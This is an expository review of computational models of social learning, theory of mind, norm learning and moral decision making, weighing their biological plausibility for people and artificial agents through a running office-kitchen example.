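# Computational mechanisms for theory of mind, norm psychology and moral decision making in artificial agents

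## What has to be explained, and what counts as an explanation?

Social cognition is the set of mental abilities people use to deal with one another, such as learning from each other, working out what others believe and want, picking up unwritten rules, and making choices that affect other people's interests. Psychologists long described these abilities in words, and many now also describe them as computations, in enough detail to run on a computer. Engineers have taken up the same abilities because some of the artificial agents they build (programs that take in a situation and act in it) have to work among people. Both groups need to know which computations could produce these abilities in an artificial agent, and which of those a brain could also carry out.

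Machines give cognitive scientists more kinds of mind to study. The field had very few for some 70 years, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Designers of interactive software have a practical interest in theory of mind. They assume, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports, that a system with some grasp of other minds will predict people's reactions better and adapt to them. Rules of conduct raise a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives as examples how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Few people could state such rules exactly, so an engineer can hardly program them directly.

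### Four capacities in one kitchen

A newcomer joins an office with a shared kitchen. Over her first week she sees that nobody uses the blue mug. Then a colleague fills it, and someone across the room frowns at him.

If she leaves the mug alone because everyone else does, that is social learning. Heyes, in *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012), defines this as learning that depends on observing or interacting with another individual, or with what that individual leaves behind. The newcomer might copy an action exactly (imitation) or adopt only its goal (emulation). She might also learn from what happens to somebody else. In experiments Heyes describes, people came to dislike a blue square after watching another person wince in front of it. Heyes treats language and deliberate teaching as separate topics, while the entry on social learning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science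 includes them. The broader definition suits artificial agents better, since many of them learn mostly from text. Heyes also warns that terms like "imitation" describe what an animal ends up learning without explaining how the learning works.

The newcomer may wonder whether the man knew whose mug it was. In doing so, she is relying on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Her answer determines whether she thinks he was being cheeky or made a mistake that she could easily make herself.

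A newcomer also has to tell whether something is forbidden or just unpopular. If nobody touches a mug for a week, there may be a rule against using it, or the mug may leak. In *Normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) distinguish statistical expectations, about what people will do, from normative ones, about what they should do. A norm is a standard of conduct in a community whose breach tends to draw disapproval or punishment. It applies to any relevant person, including the observer, and usually depends on context. For example, hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in the street. A sanction is any response that marks conduct as approved or disapproved, even a frown. Norm psychology is the set of mental processes by which people learn norms, comply with them and enforce them. The definition includes enforcement because people who adopt a norm often start to press it on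 others.

Now a colleague feels ill and needs a hot drink, and the only clean mug is the blue one. The newcomer faces a moral decision, which is a choice between actions when the interests or claims of others are at stake. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023) distinguishes moral decision making from moral judgment, such as blaming someone, and from moral emotions, sanctions and communication. Most modelling work has been on decision making. Models of judgment are scarcer, partly because judgment relies on other demanding abilities, including theory of mind. The newcomer's decision also relies on such abilities, because she has to guess whether the owner would mind and know what kind of rule she would be breaking.

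### What a test can show

The best-known test of any of these capacities is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, a child hears that Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes away. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a green box. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who follows Maxi's outdated belief says blue, while one who answers from the facts says green. The belief has to be false because a true belief would lead to the same answer as the facts. According to the entry on theory of mind in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years.

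A child can give the right answer without understanding belief, by following a cruder rule: anyone who cannot see the chocolate does not know where it is, and anyone who does not know will get it wrong. With two boxes, the only wrong choice is the blue one. To separate the two explanations, the psychologist William Fabricius added an empty red box. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that young children then chose blue half the time and red half the time, as the crude rule predicts. In a matching story, the mother comes in but leaves the chocolate where it is, so Maxi's belief is true. Young children still said that he would look in the wrong box, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Fabricius concludes that children do not understand beliefs until they are six or seven. That age is disputed, and the encyclopedia entry places the change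 in the preschool years. Still, the three-box result suggests that some children pass the two-box task without tracking what Maxi believes.

Failure is ambiguous as well, since a child may lose track of the story. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it, Anne moves the ball to a box, and the child must predict where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph goes out of date just as a belief does, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's mind. A child who fails both this and the false-belief version may be struggling with the difficulty of the task rather than with understanding minds.

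Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. A person who watches actions A attributes mental states M through some computation f, so that M = f(A). A machine produces its own answer M′ through its own computation f′. A behavioural test checks whether M′ equals M, but not whether f′ resembles f. They give the example of a program that multiplies by looking up every product in a stored table, which gets the right answers without using the procedure people learn at school. They also discuss the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. They imagine an engineer who hears of this test and programs a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes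 into view. The robot passes the test, but we learn nothing about self-recognition from the result.

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind comes from confusing whether a model's answers match people's with whether its underlying computation does. Researchers who credit the models with theory of mind mostly point to matching answers, while sceptics alter the test items to probe the computation.

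### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of analysis. His example was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register does addition, so the order of the items does not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that produce the sum, such as decimal digits with carrying, or binary digits. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as cogs or chips.

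*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that several algorithms can achieve the same goal at the computational level. In the kitchen example, the newcomer has to learn from a handful of observations which actions will draw disapproval. She could keep a score for each mug and lower the blue one's score after the frown, or she could keep a list of possible rules and shift her confidence among them. Either way she leaves the blue mug alone by Friday evening, so a test then could not tell the two methods apart. A test on Monday might, if a plate with the same owner's name on it has appeared on the shelf, because the rule "leave other people's belongings alone" covers the plate and a score for the mug does not.

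A mechanism is a specified series of computations that produces the capacity to be explained from an agent's inputs, so a claim about a mechanism is a claim at the algorithmic level. This level matters to builders because the algorithm determines what an agent will do in situations nobody tested. Hardware still bears on the choice of algorithm, because a brain's physical details, including what it can store and how much energy it can use, limit the algorithms it could run.

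Many models of social thought describe an ideal solution to a problem, and people's answers often come close to it. Cushman (2022), in *Computational Social Psychology*, notes that such a model can clarify what a mental system is for without describing the steps people go through. A close fit is therefore good evidence about the problem people are solving but weaker evidence about how they solve it. To identify the steps, psychologists study reaction times and patterns of error, neuroscientists record from the brain, and researchers who study artificial networks can intervene directly on the networks' internal parts. A low score on a test may not mean that the ability is missing. Ku and colleagues recall the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, which also depends on things like the wording of a question.

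### A minimum of tools

Most of the candidate mechanisms draw on a small stock of formal ideas, and reinforcement learning supplies several of them. It covers methods for learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow. Reward is a number for how good an outcome is in itself, and the value of an action is the reward the agent expects from it in the long run. The basic update is

V ← V + α(r − V)

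where V is the current value of an action, r is the reward that just followed, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the prediction error, the difference between what the agent observed and what it expected.

Suppose the newcomer likes the look of the blue mug and gives it a value of 0.5. She uses it and gets a frown, which counts as −1. With α at 0.2, the error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 0.2. The value is still positive, so she is still inclined to use the mug. A second frown lowers it to −0.04. With a larger α she would learn faster, but she would also overreact to a colleague who was only having a bad morning. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, introduce models of this kind for learning by observation and for forming impressions of people. The update doesn't specify what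 r should be when somebody else gets the frown.

Choosing by stored values like this one is model-free. The agent keeps a running score for each action but no record of the reasons for that score. In model-based choice, the agent uses a model of what each action leads to, multiplies the reward of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. If the newcomer expects a frown (−1) with probability 0.7 and a pleasant coffee (0.5) otherwise, the mug is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55.

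The two methods can give different values when circumstances change. Suppose the owner goes on leave and the chance of a frown drops to 0.1. The model-based value rises at once to 0.35, but the stored value stays at −0.04 until she tries the mug again. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of people who sometimes plan a new route to work when the old road is under construction, and sometimes take the old road anyway. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, planning adapts faster than looking up stored values but takes far more computation.

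Planning needs beliefs about things the agent cannot see, and Bayes' rule states how evidence should change them. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | hⱼ) P(hⱼ)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. Suppose the newcomer starts with a probability of 0.2 that the mug is forbidden and 0.8 that it is merely unpopular. The week of disuse barely changes these probabilities, because she would expect it under either hypothesis. But if she would expect a frown with probability 0.6 when the mug is forbidden and 0.05 when it is unpopular, the frown raises the probability that it is forbidden to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

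All these numbers are invented. In a real agent, the hard part is getting values like the 0.6 and the 0.05, which requires a causal model of how people react to things. Cushman calls such a model domain-specific, meaning that it serves only one kind of problem, while the rule that uses it is the same in vision, memory and theory of mind. Except in special cases, exact Bayesian inference also requires too much computation to be practical, so any real system has to approximate it.

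Artificial neural networks learn without anyone writing down such a model. A network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and passes on a number that depends on the total. During training, a procedure measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model is a large network trained this way to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers often train it further to follow instructions and to act.

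Such networks have billions of weights, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes how hard it has become to say what any one weight is for, or what procedure produces a decision. In Marr's terms, engineers know the training objective and the hardware, but not the algorithm in between.

The training objective can give a clue to how a model produces its answers. Ku and colleagues describe tests by McCoy and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29, so the model was not counting the way people do. A tester who had tried only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count.

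## What does biological plausibility require?

A brain's physical details limit the algorithms it can run, so a mechanism that works well in a machine may not be possible in a person. Researchers call a mechanism biologically plausible if it is consistent with what they know of how brains learn, develop, store information and use energy. A mechanism can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so this section treats five separately: the learning rule, the amount of data, the information available at birth, the time and energy used, and the fit with how social abilities develop and break down.

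### The learning rule

Nearly all large neural networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The network first turns an input into an output, layer by layer. The procedure then carries the output's error back from the last layer to the first. The error it assigns to a unit is

δ = f′ × Σ wₖδₖ

where δₖ is the error of the k-th unit that this unit feeds, wₖ is the weight of the connection to it, and f′ is the slope of the unit's own response. Suppose a unit with a slope of 1 feeds a single output unit through a weight of 2, and the output is 0.5 too high. The unit's error is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the procedure adjusts its incoming weights accordingly.

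Backpropagation uses each forward weight again to send the error back. A computer can look the weight up, but a synapse, the connection between two neurons, carries signals in only one direction. A brain would therefore need a second connection for the error, with a strength that matched the first. Neuroscientists recognised this problem in the 1980s and long took it as evidence that brains cannot backpropagate, according to the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026). *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) lists further objections. The backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass ends, and the network has to store all its activity in between, whereas animals go on perceiving while they learn. Neurons also communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, which lack the well-defined slope which backpropagation needs.

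One substitute, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. It can work because the forward weights change until the random feedback pushes them in roughly the right direction. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the plain version reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. A variant called Weight Mirror, which also adjusts the feedback weights, did far better, with an error rate of 23.4 per cent against 22.9 per cent for backpropagation. The Bern researchers have proposed how real synapses could make such adjustments. If the connection between two neurons is stronger in one direction, one neuron will make the other fire more often than the reverse, and each synapse can detect this from the spikes that reach it. Backpropagation was still the most accurate method in the researchers' tests.

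In predictive coding, by contrast, each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and separate error neurons encode the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. When the correct answer is supplied at the output, the network settles into a state that keeps these errors small. Each synapse then changes according to the activity on one side of it and the error on the other, both of which are available at the synapse. Under certain conditions, these changes equal those of backpropagation.

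Depth has been the main problem. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark in which accuracy on small images fell from 85.51 per cent in a 5-layer network to 70.44 per cent in an 18-layer one. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, were the first to train a predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet. The right label was missing from its top five predictions 13.23 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent with backpropagation. Their best version compares two settled states of the network for each image, one nudged towards the right label and one away from it. They acknowledge that this is harder to justify from neuroscience.

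*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cortex that learns continuously, without separate phases. It has one population of neurons for representations and another for errors, and it closely approximates backpropagation. The paper cites recordings from humans, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond to a mismatch between expected and actual stimuli. These recordings make error neurons credible, but they don't show that the brain uses them to learn as the model does. How the brain determines which synapses to change is still unknown, as *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* acknowledges. Nobody has yet trained a large language model with a purely local rule.

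The old objection to backpropagation is therefore weaker than it was, but it still has some force. It also applies to some theories of social cognition more than others. The value update in the kitchen example needs only a single prediction error, which a brain could broadcast as a chemical signal to all recently active synapses. Al Mubasher and Awad describe learning rules of this type, which are biologically plausible but cannot train many layers. They also assess the plausibility of a network's learning rule separately from that of the computation it performs once trained. A language model could thus use a biologically implausible rule to learn a procedure that people also use.

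### Data

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates that a child hears about 13,000 words a day, or roughly 19 million in the first four years. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) uses a higher rate for children, 10 million words a year, at which a child would need 140,000 years to hear that many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) estimates that even BERT, a small model from 2018, was trained on the equivalent of 320 years.

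Word counts leave out much of what children get, since children also see and touch things, are spoken to directly, and can answer back. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) therefore treats word-count comparisons as order-of-magnitude estimates only. Since 2023, a competition called the BabyLM Challenge has tested what models can learn from less text, usually at most 10 million or 100 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. Grammar improved acceptably as the data grew, but performance on meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than it did in models trained on synthetic text. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to get social understanding from child-sized transcripts alone.

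Children also get better at learning words. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a growth model to the vocabularies of 1,841 children. Its key exponent is 1 if a given amount of speech always teaches the same amount, and higher if later speech teaches more. The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the dataset, while those of language models trained on 24 million words of speech to children stayed near 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank suggests that maturing brains and the language children already know both contribute. The evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, so it can't separate their effects.

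The newcomer in the kitchen learned a good deal from one frown, and brains seem able to learn this way. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a form of learning that needs no repetition. A mechanism that needed a thousand corrections to learn each rule would fail the data test, even if it ended up behaving well. A mechanism that learns each new rule from one correction, but only after training on a trillion words, is harder to judge, because the result depends on whether that training corresponds to anything in a human life or in human evolution.

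### Innate information

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that comparisons between artificial networks and children should include evolution. A network usually starts from random weights, while a child starts with a brain that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe the training of many networks about as well as "supervised learning" does. But the results of evolution have to pass through the genome, which is small.

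The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds 2 bits, giving the genome a capacity of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Zador assumes the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or some 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it described wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would fit in a tiny fraction of its genome.

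A human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, describes a grid of any size. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be an advantage, because wiring rules short enough to fit in the genome are likely to be general.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea with two artificial networks. The larger one did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, which stood in for the genome, took the labels of any two units in the larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated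 the cycle. In the digit task, 1,973 numbers in the small network encoded 636,010 in the large one, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the rebuilt network was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a network with random weights and 98 per cent for a fully trained one. In a video game, performance was maintained at about 3,500-fold compression.

These ratios are far short of 600,000, and the cycle passes learned weights directly to the next generation, which biological evolution cannot do. The benefits were also narrower than Zador's argument might suggest. On a set of colour photographs, compressed networks performed better at first but learned no faster than other networks. An initial advantage on digits even slightly slowed the learning of clothing pictures, although some features transferred between more complex sets of images.

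All of this is compatible with innate social knowledge, since 775 megabytes could hold a great many rules, but it limits the form such knowledge can take. In Zador's example, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but each monkey has to learn which face belongs to whom. Similarly, a genome might make people sensitive to frowns, but it cannot encode anything about blue mugs. A theory of innate social drives therefore also has to explain how those drives attach to concepts that the brain learns only after birth, which is the problem *Neuroscience of human social instincts* starts from.

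### Time and energy

Bayes' rule requires a sum over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows very quickly. Suppose the newcomer describes each situation in the kitchen by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the mug has a name on it and whether its owner is away. That gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. A rule marks each one as allowed or forbidden, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. A sixth feature raises the number to about 18 billion billion.

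Reasoning about minds can require just as much computation. The newcomer reasons recursively if she thinks about what the owner thinks she thinks. In the simulations of *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, an agent that reasons to depth k, with M possible models of the other agent, has to solve Mᵏ planning problems, which is 1,000 for ten models and a depth of three. The paper describes this amount of computation as a limit on the simulations' biological plausibility.

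Theory of mind reasoning can be hard even when beliefs are not deeply nested inside one another. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* analyses a formal version of the Sally-Anne story and finds that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method for solving it stays practical as the problem grows. Limiting the depth of nesting did not help. The problem became manageable only with limits on both the number of steps in the story and the number of possible events at each step.

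These results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with children passing false-belief tasks. Everyday stories may be short enough to be easy, or people may take shortcuts. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points to one likely shortcut. When people work out what someone is trying to do, they must think of a few plausible goals, because there are too many possible ones to go through. Intractability therefore refutes the claim that people carry out the exact calculation, but not a Bayesian model at Marr's computational level. Anyone who proposes a Bayesian mechanism needs to say which approximation it uses.

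Energy use is harder to assess because it depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts. Its neurons send a signal only when their input is strong enough, and some experimental chips work in a similar way. Al Mubasher and Awad report that one of these chips, Loihi, used up to a million times less energy than an ordinary processor on a particular mathematical problem. An algorithm's high energy use in a data centre is therefore weak evidence that a brain could not run it.

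### Development and selective impairments

If people use a certain mechanism, it should develop in the order that children's abilities do. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, set out a rough timetable:

| Age | What children begin to do |
|---|---|
| 6 months | tell the movement of living things from that of objects |
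| 12 months | share attention to an object with someone else |
| 14–18 months | understand desires and intentions, partly from where people look |
| 18–24 months | tell pretence from reality |
| 3–4 years | understand false beliefs, though not reliably until 5 or 6 |
| 6–7 years | understand irony and sarcasm |

Some of these ages are in dispute, as Fabricius's three-box experiment showed. Even so, a mechanism that handled desires and false beliefs equally well from the start would not fit the order in which children come to understand them. Experience also matters. Children with siblings at home, or with parents who often talk about what people think and feel, tend to do better on theory-of-mind tests. In a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins, environment accounted for more of the variation than genes did, although a smaller study of three-year-olds found some genetic influence.

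Impairments are another kind of evidence, since an ability that can fail alone probably depends on something that other abilities don't need. Autistic children often have difficulty with false-belief tasks, whatever their general intelligence. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder often have trouble with attention and planning, yet their theory of mind remains intact. Langley and colleagues take this contrast to suggest that theory of mind is independent of other cognitive functions. That seems too strong, because they also report that its development is tied to language and, to some extent, to planning and self-control. Abilities can depend on each other while a child is acquiring them and still work independently later.

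One experiment separates moral judgment from conduct. Autistic and non-autistic children both judged correctly which of two other children had behaved well, but only the non-autistic children then cooperated differently with those two. This result would be hard to explain if a single process produced both the judgment and the cooperation. But it averages over children who vary considerably within each group, so it can only be general evidence against a mechanism.

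### When an artificial agent should meet these tests

All five tests apply to a mechanism proposed as an account of how people think. Failing one may count against only part of the account. For example, the computation may be plausible even if the learning rule is not. An artificial agent can also be evidence about people without copying them in every respect. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* describes an argument by Warstadt and Bowman that a model is a good stand-in for human linguistic knowledge if it does well after training on no more input than a person gets. The same argument would apply to a model that learned to track beliefs from no more than a four-year-old has seen and heard.

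Some builders adopt plausibility as a design constraint because they want an agent that works like a brain or expect somebody to build one. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* looks for an account of social drives that fits behaviour, evolution and neurons and could be written almost as a program. The motive is that a future general AI may use algorithms like the brain's, and its designers would want it to care about people. Much like the genome, they could specify drives and learning rules in advance but not the concepts the agent later acquires. Chip designers have a more immediate reason to care about local learning rules, since moving information over long distances takes time and energy.

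Other engineers use the brain only as a source of ideas, so none of the tests applies to their work. For example, the layout of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, which search for the same features everywhere in an image. Engineers train these networks by backpropagation and judge them by how well they recognise objects.

Zador's claim that only a machine built like a brain could do what we ask of intelligent machines now looks too strong. He rejects the argument that an artificial agent need not resemble a brain, just as an aeroplane need not flap its wings. A plane is faster than a bird but cannot dive into the water for a fish, and he argues that what we ask of intelligent machines is matched just as closely to human abilities. In 2019 he could add that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models, trained with backpropagation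 on far more text than any child hears, have since made that example out of date.

Human social competence is still a useful model because it is the best-studied working example of how to live among people. Psychologists know roughly the order in which its parts develop, which experiences help, and some of the ways it fails. It is not a design to copy whole, though, since people are spiteful as well as kind, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* traces both tendencies to the same proposed circuit.

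The data test also matters to engineers who have no interest in brains. Someone in an office kitchen may frown at a misused mug only once a week, and no large body of text describes that kitchen's rules. Any agent that joins the office will have to learn the local rules from a few observations, whatever it learned beforehand.

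## How can an agent learn from what happens to others?

The value update tells the newcomer what to do with a frown of her own, but not with the one her colleague got for using the blue mug. The simplest extension treats his outcome as if it were hers. *Developmental Changes in Learning* gives the rule as

V ← V + αₒ(rₒ − V)

where rₒ is the reward the other person received and αₒ is a separate learning rate for observed outcomes. The bracket holds a vicarious prediction error, the difference between what she expected the mug to bring and what it brought him. If the blue mug starts at 0 and αₒ is 0.15, a frown worth −1 moves its value to 0 + 0.15 × (−1 − 0) = −0.15. She now prefers any mug with a value of 0, and she has learned this without annoying anyone.

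She can learn from his frown whether or not she feels sorry for him. But people respond differently depending on whose outcome it is. *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* (Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher, 2025) describes a study of adolescents in which the ventral striatum, a brain region that responded to their own rewards, also responded to rewards for their best friends but not for strangers.

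The rule goes wrong when the same action has different consequences for different people. It stores one value for each mug, regardless of who uses it. If the mug's owner drinks from it and everyone smiles, the update raises the mug's value for the newcomer too, although she would still get a frown for drinking from it.

### Learning from choices alone

On most mornings the newcomer sees which mugs people take but not whether they are pleased with their choices. She can still learn from those choices in several ways.

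In the simplest form of imitation, she takes whichever available mug she last saw a colleague take. A slower form keeps a score A for each action:

A ← A + α(1 − A)

The score rises towards 1 whenever somebody performs the action, and a matching rule lowers it towards −1 when they choose something else. The term in brackets is now an action prediction error, because it compares what the person did with how strongly the observer expected it. The action need not be a bodily movement. *Social learning in humans and other animals* describes macaques that learned the order in which to touch a set of pictures, regardless of the movements required.

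Emulation starts with working out the goal behind an action. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal g after an action a. The value of an option i is then

V(i) = Σ P(gⱼ | a) × s(i, gⱼ)

where s is how well the option serves each goal. Suppose the newcomer thinks a colleague wants either a hot drink or a large one, with a probability of 0.5 each. He takes a small insulated mug and leaves a large china one. Someone who wanted a large drink would not have done that, so the probability that he wants a hot one rises to 1. The next day his mug is in the dishwasher. If the newcomer only imitates, she has nothing to copy, but if she emulates and wants a hot drink too, she takes the other insulated mug. This example assumes that he knew what was in the cupboard. Inferring beliefs as well as goals is harder, and the next section takes it up.

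Decision biasing adds a temporary bonus, b, to an option that others chose. Many models turn values into choices with a rule called softmax, which for two options is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A + b − V_B)))

where β is choice sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Suppose two mugs have equal values and the newcomer has just seen colleagues use one of them. With a bonus of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2, she picks that mug with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task* uses a similar bonus for people searching in pairs, which is larger for options close to the partner's last choice. The stored values stay as they were, so once the bonus lapses the newcomer goes back to choosing each mug half the time.

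With value shaping, another person's choice changes the stored value itself:

V ← V + αᵢ(1 − V)

Value shaping treats a colleague's choice as if it had been a reward of 1. With an imitation rate αᵢ of 0.15, seeing one colleague take a mug raises its value from 0 to 0.15, and seeing five do so raises it to 0.56. At the same sensitivity, she would then choose it over a mug worth 0 with probability 0.75, even on a Saturday when she is alone in the office. The arithmetic is the same as in the slower form of imitation, but imitation keeps a separate score for what other people do, whereas value shaping changes the value she also learns from her own experience of coffee and frowns.

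### Experiments that separate the algorithms

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) tested decision biasing against value shaping. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won more often (70 per cent of the time against 30 in one experiment, and 60 against 40 in another). Between their own turns, they watched what they believed was another participant choosing between the same symbols, but did not see whether that player won. A computer actually made these choices, picking the better symbol either 80 or 20 per cent of the time.

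Participants sometimes had several turns in a row after a demonstration. The demonstration's influence persisted across these turns, as value shaping predicts. If it had only biased the next decision, its influence should have faded by the second turn. When the other player was good, value shaping best described an estimated 90 per cent of the 24 participants in the first experiment and virtually all the relevant participants in the second, which had 44. It also came first among four models in data from another 302 people, though it best described a smaller share of them, 53 per cent. A more elaborate model, in which the learner infers the other player's preferences and then leans towards them, did worse.

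*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* points out that models of learning in groups have generally assumed decision biasing, in which watching others affects people's choices but not their own values. This assumption could matter for groups as well as individuals. If watching others does change people's own values, an office habit could continue after everyone who had a reason for it has left.

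Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, studied how people choose between copying an action and inferring a goal. Participants played three slot machines that paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and the valuable colour changed without warning. Each machine displayed its chances of paying out each colour. On two-thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of a partner who knew which colour was valuable, and on the rest they played for themselves. One machine was unavailable on each trial. Participants could copy the partner's last choice if it was still available, or they could infer the valuable colour, which might favour a different machine.

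Thirty people did this in a brain scanner, and another thirty did it in a second study whose analysis the researchers had registered in advance. The best of the registered models mixed the two strategies:

P(choice) = ω P(emulation) + (1 − ω) P(imitation)

The weight ω shifted from trial to trial towards the strategy with the more reliable predictions. In the first study, this model predicted 76.5 per cent of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 71.3 per cent for the best imitation-only model and 68.3 per cent for the best emulation-only model. Guessing would have been right half the time. The average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the valuable colour changed often and the machines' odds were clear, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the odds were unclear. The pattern was the same in the second study.

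In both studies, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the left temporoparietal junction varied with the reliability of emulation. The temporoparietal junction is often active when people think about other minds. The brain signals expected for learned imitation scores did not replicate, so the researchers tried a model in which people repeat the partner's most recent available action whenever emulation is unreliable. This model had fewer parameters than the earlier one and predicted choices equally well in the first study and slightly better in the second (76.2 per cent against 74.9). The researchers devised it after seeing the data from both studies, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

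Participants in the two projects thus appear to have learned in different ways, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the experiments of Najar and colleagues, people also won and lost points of their own, so a simple adjustment to their existing values was enough. The slot-machine players could find out which colour was valuable only by watching their partner, and the colours on the machines made the partner's goal easy to infer. There were also only three possible goals. An ordinary kitchen has far more, and the computation required for Bayesian inference, discussed in the previous section, would give people a further reason to copy instead.

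### Whom to copy

Copying everyone equally would be a poor strategy. Participants in the symbol game largely ignored the player who chose badly, although they never saw that player's results. Najar and colleagues explain this with a second update, which adjusts the imitation rate:

αᵢ ← αᵢ + αₘ(τ − αᵢ)

Here τ is 1 when the other player chooses the option that the learner currently thinks best, and 0 otherwise, while αₘ sets how quickly trust changes. The rate starts at 0 and rises as the two agree. This changing rate fitted choices better than a fixed one in both of their main experiments. It needs very little computation, but it measures agreement rather than skill, so a newcomer with mistaken ideas about the mugs would come to trust the colleagues who shared those ideas.

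People also use signs of competence from outside the task to decide whom to copy. This is an example of prestige bias, a preference for learning from those who seem successful or skilled. In the data from 302 people, the better of two demonstrators chose correctly 84 per cent of the time and the worse one 60 per cent. Half the participants also saw the demonstrators' scores on a reasoning test, which were 28 out of 30 for the better player and 15 for the worse. Only the participants who saw these scores copied the better player more. The scores matched performance in the game, so the experiment can't show how far people would follow an impressive score that was irrelevant to the task.

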